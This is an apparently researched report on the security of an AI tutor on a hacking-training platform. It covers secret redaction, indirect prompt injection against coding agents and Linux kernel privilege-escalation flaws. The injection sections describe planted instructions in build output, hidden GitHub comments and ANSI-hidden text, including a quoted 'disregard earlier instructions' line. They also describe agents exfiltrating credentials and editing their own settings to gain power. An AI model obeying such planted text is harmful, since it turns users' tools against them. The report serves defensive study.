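A redaction program searches text for strings that match the format of known kinds of secrets and replaces them. It works best on tokens with a distinctive prefix. It can't reliably find passwords, because a password can be any string. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, lists what the recorder's scanner misses, including passwords, database addresses that contain a password, several cloud companies' keys, and personal data in general. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), existing detectors were built to find secrets written into source code and do not cover those that a program prints to the terminal.

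Redaction can also make an agent nearly useless. Xia and Park gave four models 200 test tasks. With the original text, the models completed between 93.5% and 100% of the tasks. When a program replaced sensitive values with generic labels, each model completed only 2.5%, because the agents could no longer write commands with working file paths. More specific labels raised success to between 20.5% and 38.5%. But in a separate test, redaction with that sort of label still leaked 23.5% of the planted credentials, because some appeared in pieces that a reader could put back together.

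Xia and Park's system, SlotGuard, replaces each secret with a fake one of the same format and stores the pairing. The model works with the fake, and SlotGuard restores the real value on the user's machine when a command needs it. In their tests on synthetic data, SlotGuard leaked none of 852 planted credentials, and the models completed between 89.5% and 100% of the tasks. Xia and Park do not guarantee that it will find every secret in real use.

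Redaction would probably hinder a tutor less than it hindered these agents, because a tutor only has to discuss commands, not run them. But security exercises are full of keys, encoded strings and passwords that students are supposed to examine, and a strict filter could remove what a student is asking about.

If a filter runs only before researchers publish a dataset, the provider and the platform already have any secrets in the data. Khan and K S filter their log before storing anything. By default, they leave out messages, commands and command output, and they replace anything in the remaining text that looks like a credential. They found no credentials in the result. This log is useful for checking what an agent did, but a tutor needs the command output that the log leaves out.

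### Excluding files and capturing less

A platform can tell the collector to ignore certain paths, such as the folder for login keys or a project's file of environment variables. This is easy to set up, and it keeps the contents of an ignored configuration file from leaving the machine when a student edits it and then asks a question. The collector can still capture those contents if a command prints them or the student copies the file under another name. Ignoring paths also doesn't protect a variable that exists only in a running program's memory.

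SENSAI records terminal output all the time, so capturing only on request would reduce the collector's own records. A stricter tutor could accept only the lines that the learner selects. But beginners often select the wrong ones, like the learner who left out the crucial line of an error, and a selected error message can also contain the token. Students rarely changed the default, so a tutor with sharing off at the start would probably receive much less context, even from students who would not have minded sending it.

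### Keeping text briefly, or keeping it local

Short retention limits how much an intruder can find on any one day, but it doesn't protect a token that somebody has already copied, and tokens often stay valid after the logs are deleted. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets that leaked in 2022 were still valid when it wrote its 2026 report. A platform that deletes its terminal records after a week also has no control over copies held by the provider or in an instructor's notes. Research is a reason to keep records longer, since Tompkins and colleagues could not have labelled their questions months later if the platform had deleted them.

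Running the model on the platform's own servers removes the outside provider's copies, which are the ones the platform controls least. The collector's records, the research log and the instructors' access all remain. The platform would have to buy and maintain suitable hardware and secure the model's logs itself. A small local model can also help with redaction. Xia and Park used one to find sensitive file names that fixed rules missed, but it typically took about 0.7 seconds, while the rules processed a whole turn of the conversation in about 14 millionths of a second.

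### Showing people what will be sent

A person who previews an upload can recognise private material that no pattern describes, such as a client's name or an unannounced project. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays developers' past chats with new agents, shows how such a preview might work. Before uploading anything, participants choose which chats to share and see which sensitive details the software will delete. The preview page describes the upload, which includes every command the agent ran, its output, and the contents of every file the agent read or wrote in the uploaded part of the chat.

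That is reasonable for a single decision about an old chat, but the median participant in the 2025 course sent the tutor 353 questions, and few people would read a full preview that many times. Beginners may also fail to recognise a token. One engineer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) advised colleagues to "be careful what you feed the AI", which is hard when software gathers the text automatically. A more practical preview might list the included files and terminals and interrupt the student only when a scanner finds something suspicious, though it would not warn about anything the scanner missed.

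Tompkins and colleagues recommend displaying the context to students, mainly so that they don't supply the same things twice. The display would also show students that their files were leaving the platform.

### After a leak

Revoking a leaked token makes every copy useless, including those nobody knows about. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their credentials in June 2024 after it detected unauthorised access to secrets stored on its platform. A token that expires within hours and gives access to only one project limits the damage even if its owner never notices the leak. Such tokens are still uncommon among agent tools. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a system that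 can issue short-lived tokens with limited rights. Revocation does not help with names, file paths or unpublished work, which stay private only if they never leave the machine.

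## How can text on a screen or in a file steer the agent?

The text an observing agent reads can do as much harm as the text it sends out, because much of what it reads comes from strangers. Security researchers call an attack an indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read later, like the job applicant's CV in the earlier example.

Almost anything in a workspace can carry instructions that steer the agent, including program output, error messages, comments in source code, the README file that introduces a project, and even file names. In their 2026 article, Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant that added file names to the model's context. A file name alone could make the assistant send out private data.

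Rule files, the standing instructions that many coding assistants load automatically, are probably the easiest place to attack. An attacker using a README has to get the model to mistake data for an instruction, but a model is supposed to follow a rule file. Developers often copy these files from people they don't know. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the rule files for their tests from a public collection that GitHub users had starred more than 33,000 times.

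Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the likely victim depends on who can write in a given place. A project's maintainers write its README, which visitors' agents read. Anyone with a GitHub account can file a bug report, and the maintainers' own agents read it, often with permission to change the project.

### The failed build, with a tutor and with an agent

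In the earlier example, a learner's build fails and the learner asks the tutor why. An attacker could have planted the last line of the build's output, which recommends a command as the fix.

SENSAI's model has to explain an error, and the planted line contains an explanation that fits. If the model uses that explanation, the tutor's answer recommends the command. The command can do harm only if the learner types it. It then runs inside the exercise container with the learner's permissions, or as root if the learner is in practice mode.

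A wary learner might first ask what the command does. Wariness was fairly common in the 2025 course, where Tompkins and colleagues found that only 40.6% of surveyed students agreed that they could trust the tutor's information. But the planted advice would appear to come from the tutor, with no sign that it came from the project.

A tutor's answer can also cause harm before the learner does anything. SENSAI formats its answers in Markdown, a text format that can include images. In a well-known attack, the model writes an image address that contains private text, and the reader's browser sends that text to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists this among the recurring ways to steal data. A chat page can prevent the attack by refusing images from outside addresses. Nelson and colleagues do not say whether SENSAI's page does so.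 If it doesn't, the tutor could leak text from the learner's terminal even if it had no tools.

Suppose the user asks an acting agent, rather than the tutor, to fix the build. The agent runs the build and reads the output. The model proposes the planted command as its next step and, if the user has turned off approval, the command runs at once. The result goes back to the model, which can try again if the command failed. In one test that Liu and colleagues describe, planted text gave an assistant only a goal, to find cloud credentials. The assistant began by searching the whole disk and, when that was too slow, narrowed the search to the home directory.

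In this example, though, the attacker's code was already running on the machine because the learner typed `make`, and it could have read the learner's files without any AI. The planted line helps the attacker only if it gives them access to something the build can't reach. For example, an agent that can take actions may have a GitHub login that the build cannot use, or the learner may later follow the tutor's advice again on a personal laptop, outside the container.

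Injection matters more when nobody has run the attacker's code. Nakibly and Babo found such a case in the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report there. The report contained a comment that GitHub does not display, with instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

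### Text that the model reads and the person doesn't

A terminal can hide text in a similar way. Its output can contain ANSI escape codes, which are commands that control the cursor and text colour. Each code begins with an escape character, which the terminal acts on but does not display.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* describes several ways to use terminal codes to hide text from a person while the model still receives all of it. An attacker can print text in the same colour as the background, or print an instruction, move the cursor back and write something harmless over it, such as a report that a security scan found no problems. Clearing the screen hides longer passages.

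Trail of Bits tested this technique on Claude Code 0.2.76, an early release that did not filter escape codes from the output of connected tools. The test included an invisible sentence saying that the user's Windows machines had to download software from a particular server. When the user later asked a related question, the model recommended that server, which would belong to the attacker in a real attack.

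In May 2026, jqwik, a real library for testing Java programs, used the same trick. *Protestware for coding agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that version 1.10.0 printed a sentence telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code, followed by a control code that erased the line. A person at a terminal did not see the sentence, but it remained in captured output, which is what a coding agent receives. A user noticed it two days after the release. The maintainer, who considers generative AI unethical, called the line "openly communicated resistance".

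The project's guide to jqwik 1.10.1 confirms this. It describes the message under the heading "Anti-AI Usage Clause" and says that it is there to discourage agents. The wording is milder than before. The message tells AI agents not to use the library and to ignore the results of its tests, and people can see it too unless they turn on a setting that hides it. An agent that obeyed could still do damage by ignoring a failed test and delivering broken code.

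One user of the earlier version reported that Claude Code noticed the sentence, gave a warning and deleted nothing. Nesbitt is more concerned that the usual security tools had nothing to flag. They scan for packages that contact the network, write files or disguise their code, and jqwik only printed plain text. The maintainer had also released it in the normal way, so it would have passed a check that the package was genuine.

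A collector that reconstructs the screen would have dropped the sentence that jqwik erased, but it might keep text in the background's colour, because those characters are still on the screen. Trail of Bits recommends replacing the escape character with a visible placeholder before output reaches the terminal, so that the person can read the hidden words. Making this replacement only in the model's copy would achieve little, because the model would still receive the planted words.

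### When the model's answer controls the terminal

Models can also write escape codes. If a program prints a model's answer straight to a terminal, an attacker who controls the answer can control parts of the terminal.

Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* demonstrates this with a small program that has GPT-4o summarise a document or web page and prints the summary. A hostile page made the model produce codes that changed the text colour, moved the cursor and cleared the screen. A more serious demonstration produced a clickable link whose address contained private text from the context. Another placed text on the user's clipboard, and in some terminals a command pasted from there would run immediately. In Apple's Terminal, a code could trigger an internet address lookup that leaked private text without a click.

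The simple fix is for the program to print control characters as visible symbols unless it has a reason not to. This problem affects coding agents that run in a terminal, but not SENSAI, because its answers appear on a web page, where terminal codes do nothing.

Terminal programs can have a flaw similar to the one that underlies prompt injection. iTerm2, a terminal program for Macs, can exchange messages with a helper script on a remote machine through ordinary terminal output. Nguyen (2026), in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, reports that iTerm2 accepted these messages without checking that they came from a real helper. A text file could imitate the helper, so just displaying the file could cause a program to run. The developers fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026, a day after it was reported, but the fix had not reached the stable version by mid-April.

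On an unpatched terminal, following the advice to inspect a suspicious file before an agent reads it could have triggered an attack. A viewer that shows control characters as symbols is safer.

### Success rates in 2025

In May 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran the first large test of whether text in files can steer coding assistants. They wrote 314 attack texts based on a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, placed them in rule files and gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot a routine request to reorganise a project's code. Both assistants were set to run commands without asking for approval.

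When Cursor chose the model itself, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Assistants running the same two models were also compared on one project.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

The software counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a command that matched even part of the intended one. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the software on 99.1% of them. In 89.6% of the successes, the assistant had carried out the whole harmful action.

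Rewording the developer's request made little difference, and in a smaller test with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded whatever the developer asked for. The framing of the attack mattered far more. When Liu and colleagues removed the parts that made the command look like a required step with a technical purpose, none of the 20 attacks succeeded in one version and one succeeded in another. So even in 2025, the assistants did not run every command they found in a file.

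Security researchers found the same weakness in one product after another. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report almost every day, covering ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Devin and others. Willison observes that vendors had left a worrying number of the flaws unfixed 90 or 120 days after being notified, and that this seemed to happen mostly where a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

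### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist these attacks better, though coding agents remain vulnerable to text in project files. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on poisoned projects. In one task the user asked the agent to set up the project, with the attack in a configuration file, and in another to run the tests, with the attack in a test file. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent alerted the user, for requests in the standard wording.

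| Agent and model | Setup: success | Setup: alert | Tests: success | Tests: alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

When GPT-5.4 had tests to run, it carried out the attack in about half of the cases inside Codex and about an eighth inside OpenCode, another coding agent. The program around the model, which has its own instructions and way of presenting files, therefore seems to matter a great deal. A resistance score for a model alone is a poor guide to how well a product built on it resists attacks.

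The user's wording had more effect here than in 2025. A terse request to set up the project cut the attack's success rate against Codex with GPT-5.4 from 31.0% to 17.5%, while a vague request full of typos raised it to 37.5%. Against Claude Code, the vague request raised the rate from 5.6% to 14.3%. Judging from the percentages, each figure probably rests on about 35 to 40 attempts, so the change for Claude Code amounts to roughly three cases. If the effect is real, beginners are at greater risk because they write a lot of vague requests.

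*AutoRedClaw* (2026) planted instructions in emails, files and web pages. Seven of 30 such attacks (23.3%) succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4, and five (16.7%) succeeded against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. While under attack, Codex still completed 70.0% of the users' tasks and Claude Code only 36.7%, so some of Claude Code's resistance may come from getting less done. Attacks that went through the agent's own file of standing instructions succeeded 63.3% of the time on Codex and 13.3% on Claude Code.

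These rates cannot be compared directly with those from 2025, because the attacks and the definitions of success differ. They do qualify a claim in a Google DeepMind report. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) says that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, but the claim concerns benchmarks in which an agent has a few simple tools and one of them returns a planted passage. A coding agent is supposed to follow instructions in a project's files, which may make it harder for the model to tell a planted instruction from a legitimate one.

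Laboratory attacks may also be better than most real ones. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks. More than half targeted the maintainers' own agents, and a fifth named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the agent. When the researchers replayed the attacks offline to five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

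This count is a minimum because it covers only GitHub and leaves out attacks written in plain sight. Two thirds of the 2,281 findings were legitimate hidden notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents. Some of these notes recorded that an agent had approved a change, and anyone who can comment can forge such a note.

### Learners who want the answer

On a teaching platform, students may themselves try to steer the model. SENSAI's context therefore contains no solutions, so a student who tricks the tutor into reciting it gains little. When Nelson and colleagues had extra information that would help the tutor and that students were allowed to know, they added it to the exercise's description or output, where every student could read it.

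*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports their caution. It tested models that held secrets against an automated attacker that could revise its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret, Gemini and GPT within ten rounds. A learner, much like that attacker, can read each reply and try again.

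One defence withstood 15,000 attacks by having an ordinary program check each answer for the secrets before delivering it. This would work for a flag, which is a fixed string, but it would not reliably stop a tutor from giving away a solution, which can be explained in many different ways.

Tompkins and colleagues saw persistent requests but no systematic attempts to trick the tutor. One student asked six times, with small variations, for the steps of a cryptography exercise, and the tutor eventually gave enough information for a solution. Among the longer conversations, students requested a full solution in 25.8% of those in which they relied on the tutor to find their problems and 11.8% of those in which they led with specific questions.

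Besides the students' knowledge that they were being recorded, two features of the study limit what can be learned from it about determined attackers. The team sorted questions into 16 types, but none was for attempts to manipulate the tutor, so the counts don't show how many there were. Students who wanted a quick answer also had little reason to trick the tutor into giving one, because they could use another AI tool instead. The rules forbade this, but the researchers couldn't enforce them, and one student reported switching to ChatGPT.

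The team suggests that lightly checking students' questions and instructing the tutor to guide students with questions of its own could be enough in practice. That is reasonable if the tutor's context contains nothing secret, but the study provides no evidence that it is safe to store solutions there and rely on the instructions to protect them.

Leaving the solution out also gives less protection as models improve. Many students gave up on SENSAI in 2025 because it was poor at harder exercises, which limited what they could get out of it. A stronger model could work out more of the solutions from the terminal and files alone. Only the tutor's instructions would then stop it from giving the answer to a learner who pressed for it.

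A learner controls the terminal as well as the chat box. The learner could print text in the terminal formatted like the platform's own instructions, then ask an innocent question in the chat. A platform that checked only the chat for manipulation would miss this.

### Filters, labels and training

Developers can try to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. The simplest filters delete text that people cannot see. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, no model carried out any attack after the researchers had stripped the hidden comments. This filtering takes little effort and doesn't require judging what the text means. Attackers can respond by putting their instructions in visible text, but then a person might notice them.

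Visible text is harder to filter. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they excluded text from repository owners and review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. These included ordinary English, security reports that quoted attacks, and tests for software that detects attacks. False alarms would be more common in a security course, because its students regularly work with hostile text. A filter that deleted this text could remove what a student was asking about.

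A filter that uses a second model can judge meaning better than one that matches a list of phrases. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such filters are expensive because they add model calls. Most of SENSAI's model bill was for input text, so a filter that read all of that text at the same price would nearly double the bill. A smaller model would cost less but would probably miss more attacks.

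Labelling leaves the text in place and marks it as untrusted. Spotlighting alters the untrusted text throughout or puts markers around it to show the model where it came from. Another method puts a trusted reminder of the user's request before and after the untrusted text. For a tutor, the reminder might add that terminal output is evidence about the learner's work and never an instruction. The reminder adds almost no overhead, but a model may still not follow it.

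Developers can also train a model to give less weight to commands in material it has only been asked to read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that training has offered the best balance of safety and usefulness among the kinds of defence it compared. It also finds that the protection depends on the styles of attack in the training examples, so an attacker who writes in a new style may get through.

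### Attackers who adapt

Most developers have tested their defences on a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. Kurakin and colleagues describe a study from autumn 2025 in which a language model kept rewriting its attacks in response to each defence. It broke twelve defences, and its success rate rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

Results from 2026 are similar. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Five kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but four of those five failed when the attacks adapted. The exception was Progent, which limits the actions an agent may take and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model by trial and error and found no existing defence that both resisted it and let the agent do its work well.

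Kurakin and colleagues then asked whether the strongest recent models had solved the problem. There was some reason to think they had, since recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude failed less than 1% of the time on attacks collected in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan.

The test had 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's request and receives a planted instruction to do something unrelated. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to enter a reading in a health tracker. Teams of AI agents wrote the attacks. They saw how the target model responded to each attempt and how close the attempt came to working, posted notes on a shared board, and built on each other's best versions. An attack counted as a success only if the model used exactly the tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the right details.

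Attacks succeeded even against the most robust models, and every target was less resistant to more capable attacking models. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, showed remarkably little resistance despite strong scores on other tests. A school that runs such a model on its own servers to keep terminal text from an outside provider may therefore accept a greater risk of injection.

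The test favored the attackers in some ways. The planted requests were harmless, so a model that would refuse to steal a password had no such reason to refuse here. The researchers had also switched off Google's protections around Gemini. Finally, the attackers received detailed feedback, which someone who plants text in a public package seldom gets from the victim. But that person can buy access to the same coding agent and practice on it, and a learner chatting with a tutor gets feedback on every attempt.

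### Removing the power to act

Designers can limit the damage from attacks they cannot prevent. In Willison's account of the 2025 flaws, stealing data requires an agent that can access private material, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Every observing agent reads untrusted text, so designers have to restrict the other two abilities. They can redact secrets so that there is less to steal, and block ways of sending data out, such as external images in a chat page or network access for the agent's commands.

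Removing an agent's terminal access does not prevent harm if the agent can still write files. Liu and colleagues found that an assistant without direct terminal access could place a harmful command in source code that the developer would later run as part of normal work. Several of Rehberger's attacks had the agent edit its own settings files to give itself more power, so those files need particular protection.

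SENSAI is relatively safe because it can neither run commands nor write files, but an agent with those limits would be of little use for fixing a build. Progent takes a middle approach, using rules to allow only the actions a task requires. For example, an agent may need to edit source code and run tests but not read login keys or contact unknown servers. Somebody has to decide what each task requires, and if the rules allow a harmful action, Progent will not stop it.

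With a tutor, the remaining danger is that the learner will run a harmful command it recommends. The chat page could compare each recommended command with the captured terminal and file text, and warn the learner when the command appears there word for word. This check would run outside the model, so planted text could not disable the warning. An attacker could still avoid triggering it by planting a description of the command and letting the model write the command itself.

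## Why are training environments exposed to kernel and system vulnerabilities?

Learners in a training environment, where people practise a technical skill, have to run their own programs. These programs often run on the operator's server, and in a security course many of them are attacks. Restricting what a tutor can do does not restrict the learners.

Vulnerabilities in a training environment come from three sources. Staff plant some for the exercises and create others when they loosen a security setting so that an exercise will work. The rest are in the kernel that the learners share, and may be undiscovered or known but not yet patched. DOJO, the software behind pwn.college, is exposed to all three.

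### Planted flaws and the protected flag

A DOJO exercise program can open the root-only flag file because it is a SUID ("set user ID") program. Such a program runs with the rights of the account that owns it, in this case root, no matter who starts it.

Linux uses SUID programs for jobs such as changing a password, where an ordinary user needs root privileges for one narrow purpose. If the program has a flaw, the user may be able to use those privileges for something else. Such flaws are a serious security problem on most computers, but DOJO has users exploit them as an exercise.

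Nelson and Shoshitaishvili made sure no other file in the container is SUID, because a badly configured tool could give learners an unintended way to the flag. The platform also generates a different flag for each learner and exercise, so it can detect when a learner submits a classmate's flag.

A planted flaw of this kind endangers no one else as long as learners can't break out of the container. But a learner who solves such an exercise may be running code as root inside the container. Docker, the software that runs the containers, normally withholds many capabilities from that root account, so the account is much weaker than root on the host. It can still make some requests to the kernel that an ordinary account can't, which gives an attacker more kernel code to search for flaws.

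### Practice mode and the home directory

Some exercise programs are hard to study without root access. For example, a program that encrypts the flag must read the flag to work properly, but it can't do so under an ordinary user's debugger. DOJO's practice mode solves this by giving learners root access and a placeholder flag. Once the attack works, they repeat it in the standard mode, with the real flag and without root access.

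The home directory carries over from practice mode to standard mode, which would otherwise let a learner bypass the challenge. In practice mode, the learner could use root access to create a SUID program owned by root and save it in the home directory. After switching to standard mode, the learner could run that program to become root and read the real flag.

DOJO blocks this by mounting the home directory with the `nosuid` option, which makes the kernel ignore the SUID mark on every file there. This protection works only if the kernel enforces the option and the exercise program, which has to stay SUID, is unchanged.

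### Settings loosened for teaching

A network security exercise may need several simulated machines connected in a particular way, which an ordinary container isn't allowed to set up. DOJO permits it through user namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own list of accounts. A process can be root inside the namespace while remaining an ordinary user outside it.

Docker normally stops programs in a container from creating these namespaces. It does this with a seccomp filter, a list of rules about which system calls (requests to the kernel) a program may make. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili loosened the filter to allow calls such as `unshare`, which creates namespaces.

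A user who is root inside a namespace can configure network devices, firewall rules and encrypted connections, tasks that once required an administrator. The kernel is supposed to limit the effects to the namespace, but it handles these requests with the same code it uses for the real administrator. A flaw in that code can therefore give an ordinary user control over the whole machine.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-71066* (2026) describes one such flaw, in the part of the kernel that schedules outgoing network packets. Two operations running at the same time could make the kernel use memory it had already released. To trigger this, an attacker needed to create new user and network namespaces, which DOJO's filter is meant to allow.

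Nelson and Shoshitaishvili warned in 2024 that user namespaces open to ordinary users had "previously caused serious kernel vulnerabilities". They also noted that more vendors had come to trust the feature, and thought Docker might one day allow it by default. In 2026, however, Red Hat, a large Linux vendor, recommended turning user namespaces off for ordinary users as one way to protect against the flaws described below.

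DOJO's decision resembles EduCoder's, which gave every container a powerful capability because a few courses needed it. DOJO's version is much narrower, since the learner becomes root only inside a namespace. But in both cases, a setting that some exercises need can expose people working on other exercises. A platform could reduce this risk by loosening the filter only for exercises that need it.

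### How the platform is installed

The installation command for pwn.college starts the platform in a privileged container. This container includes the website, the database and a copy of Docker, which starts another container for each learner.

The outer container is convenient to install but adds little protection. A learner who broke out of an inner container and became root in the outer one could probably take over the host. The platform also keeps all its data in one folder, so that attacker would find both the home directories and the database there.

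Another configuration mistake, unrelated to the kernel, is keeping the default password. A new installation starts with an administrator account whose name and password are both "admin". This is harmless on a developer's laptop, but if an instructor put the site online without changing the password, strangers could log in as administrator.

### Exercises that need a broken kernel

Some exercises on pwn.college teach people to attack a kernel module, which is code that an administrator can add to a running kernel. If staff loaded a deliberately flawed module into the server's own kernel, any learner who solved the exercise could take over everyone's containers.

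DOJO therefore runs these exercises in a virtual machine inside the learner's container. A learner who exploits the planted flaw gains control of only the virtual machine's kernel. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili simulate the machine with the program QEMU, which uses the server's processor to run it nearly as fast as a real one.

The virtual machine shares the container's file system, including the home directory, so a change to a file on one side appears immediately on the other. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili added the sharing after two years of using minimal virtual machines, which discouraged students because moving and testing their code was so awkward. Complaints about this then almost disappeared.

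Because the files are shared, the virtual machine also does not isolate them. Someone who controls its kernel can change the shared files as far as QEMU allows, and can send malformed requests to the part of QEMU that serves them. The potential harm depends on QEMU's privileges in the container and on how QEMU treats files created by the virtual machine's root account, neither of which Nelson and Shoshitaishvili describe. Anything written to the home directory remains when the learner starts the next exercise, although `nosuid` should still apply to it in the container.

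A more basic limit is that the virtual machine confines only the planted flaw. The learner also has a shell outside it, in the container, where every program makes its requests to the server's real kernel. Someone who has just learned to exploit a practice kernel can try the same methods on the real one.

### One kernel under every container

A container is a set of records in the kernel's memory. The records list which files, processes and network connections a group of programs can see, and which rights each program has. The kernel checks these records whenever a program makes a request.

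If a flaw lets a program change the kernel's memory, the program may be able to edit the record of its own privileges stored there and become root on the host. Isolation then no longer protects the other containers, because the kernel that enforces it now gives the attacker administrator access.

If the server also runs a tutor that observes learners, the attacker could read every learner's files and the collector's records of their terminals. The attacker could also change what the tutor receives or the instructions it follows. The tutor's security therefore depends on the kernel, even if the tutor can only write text.

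A learner who only wants to cheat needs much less access, because root inside one container is enough to read that container's flag. With a working kernel exploit, the learner could get the flags for nearly every exercise of this type without doing the exercises. DOJO's check for shared flags would not detect this, because each flag would be the right one for that learner.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

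Three sets of closely related kernel flaws became public within about two weeks in spring 2026. All of them let an ordinary user change the kernel's copy of a file that the user was only allowed to read.

The kernel keeps recently used parts of files in memory, in the page cache, because memory is much faster than a disk. Programs that open the same file normally read the same cached copy. When a program with write permission changes the file, the kernel updates the cached page, marks it as changed and later writes it to the disk.

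Copy Fail was a bug in a module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions. The module worked "in place", using the same memory for input and output. That memory could include a cached page from a file the user had no right to change. The CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) explains that an attacker could write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file, without having to get the timing right.

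The published exploit used this to alter a SUID program in memory and gain root access. The kernel did not mark the altered memory page as changed, so the file on disk stayed the same, and checks that compare files with known-good copies could miss the attack.

The kernel developers fixed the flaw by giving the output its own memory again. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026) reproduces their explanation that working in place had brought no benefit in this module, so they could remove the code that allowed it.

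Dirty Frag consisted of two similar flaws in networking code. One was in IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other in RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system. The kernel could overwrite a cached file while processing a packet whose contents were still in the page cache.

Fragnesia was another way to trigger the same mistake in IPsec. The kernel puts a marker on packet memory that something else is also using, so that the IPsec code copies the data before decrypting it. According to the developers' account in Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026), the kernel could lose this marker when it combined two pieces of network data, and the IPsec code would then decrypt the data directly over a cached file. The fix keeps the marker when the kernel combines the pieces.

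These mistakes survived for years in code that many people had reviewed. InfoQ (2026) suggests that reviewers mostly checked whether the encryption was correct and rarely asked where the memory had come from or whether the kernel was allowed to write to it. This plausibly explains why similar flaws turned up in such different parts of the kernel.

Vendors' notices show how widespread the flaws are. The table draws on Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026), Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) and *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026), and Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026).

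| Flaw | Made public | Examples of affected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April 2026 | Ubuntu releases before 26.04, except some old kernels |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May 2026 | Ubuntu 18.04 to 26.04; Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 10 (IPsec flaw only) |
| Fragnesia | 13 May 2026 | Ubuntu 20.04 to 26.04, except some old kernels; Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 10 |

The notices give different Linux versions as the first affected by Copy Fail. The CERT Coordination Center lists 4.17, but Ubuntu had to repair 4.15, so 4.17 must be too late. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) lists 4.14, from 2017, which fits Ubuntu's list.

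### What these flaws could do to DOJO

DOJO's precautions would not have stopped a page-cache attack on a vulnerable kernel. The platform removes the SUID bit from other programs, but the exercise program must keep it. Learners usually need to read that program to study it, so an attacker could change its cached copy. The `nosuid` mount option wouldn't help, because the program is outside the home directory.

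The damage could also spread between containers without a full escape. Containers built from the same image often use a single copy of its files, and pwn.college's installation relies on OverlayFS, the Linux feature that makes this possible. The containers may then also share the files' cached pages in memory. If one learner altered a shared program there, a classmate who ran it could get the altered version.

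It is less certain how easily an attacker could then control the host. Ubuntu's notices say that all three disclosures might help someone escape a container, but nobody had published a working escape when the notices appeared. Vulners' *GHSA-M38G-VWW2-MVGX Talos Linux has a local privilege escalation from untrusted workloads* goes further for Talos Linux, a system built to run containers, and warns that an ordinary program in a container could use Copy Fail as part of an attack on the whole machine.

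By the end of June, a container escape had been clearly demonstrated with a different kernel flaw. AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a free Linux distribution, reported that an error in the code that handles fragments of internet packets let an ordinary user inside a container open a root shell on the host. Among AlmaLinux's systems, the flaw affected only version 10 and the related development release, so it was a much narrower problem than Copy Fail.

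The University of Toronto advised its staff to patch shared Linux machines and container hosts as soon as possible. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* called the later flaws especially critical on systems with many users or untrusted code, and a platform like DOJO has both.

### The delay before a fix takes effect

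A kernel fix can exist for some time before it protects a server. The kernel developers have to publish it, the Linux distribution has to build and test a new kernel, and the server's staff have to install that kernel and restart the machine.

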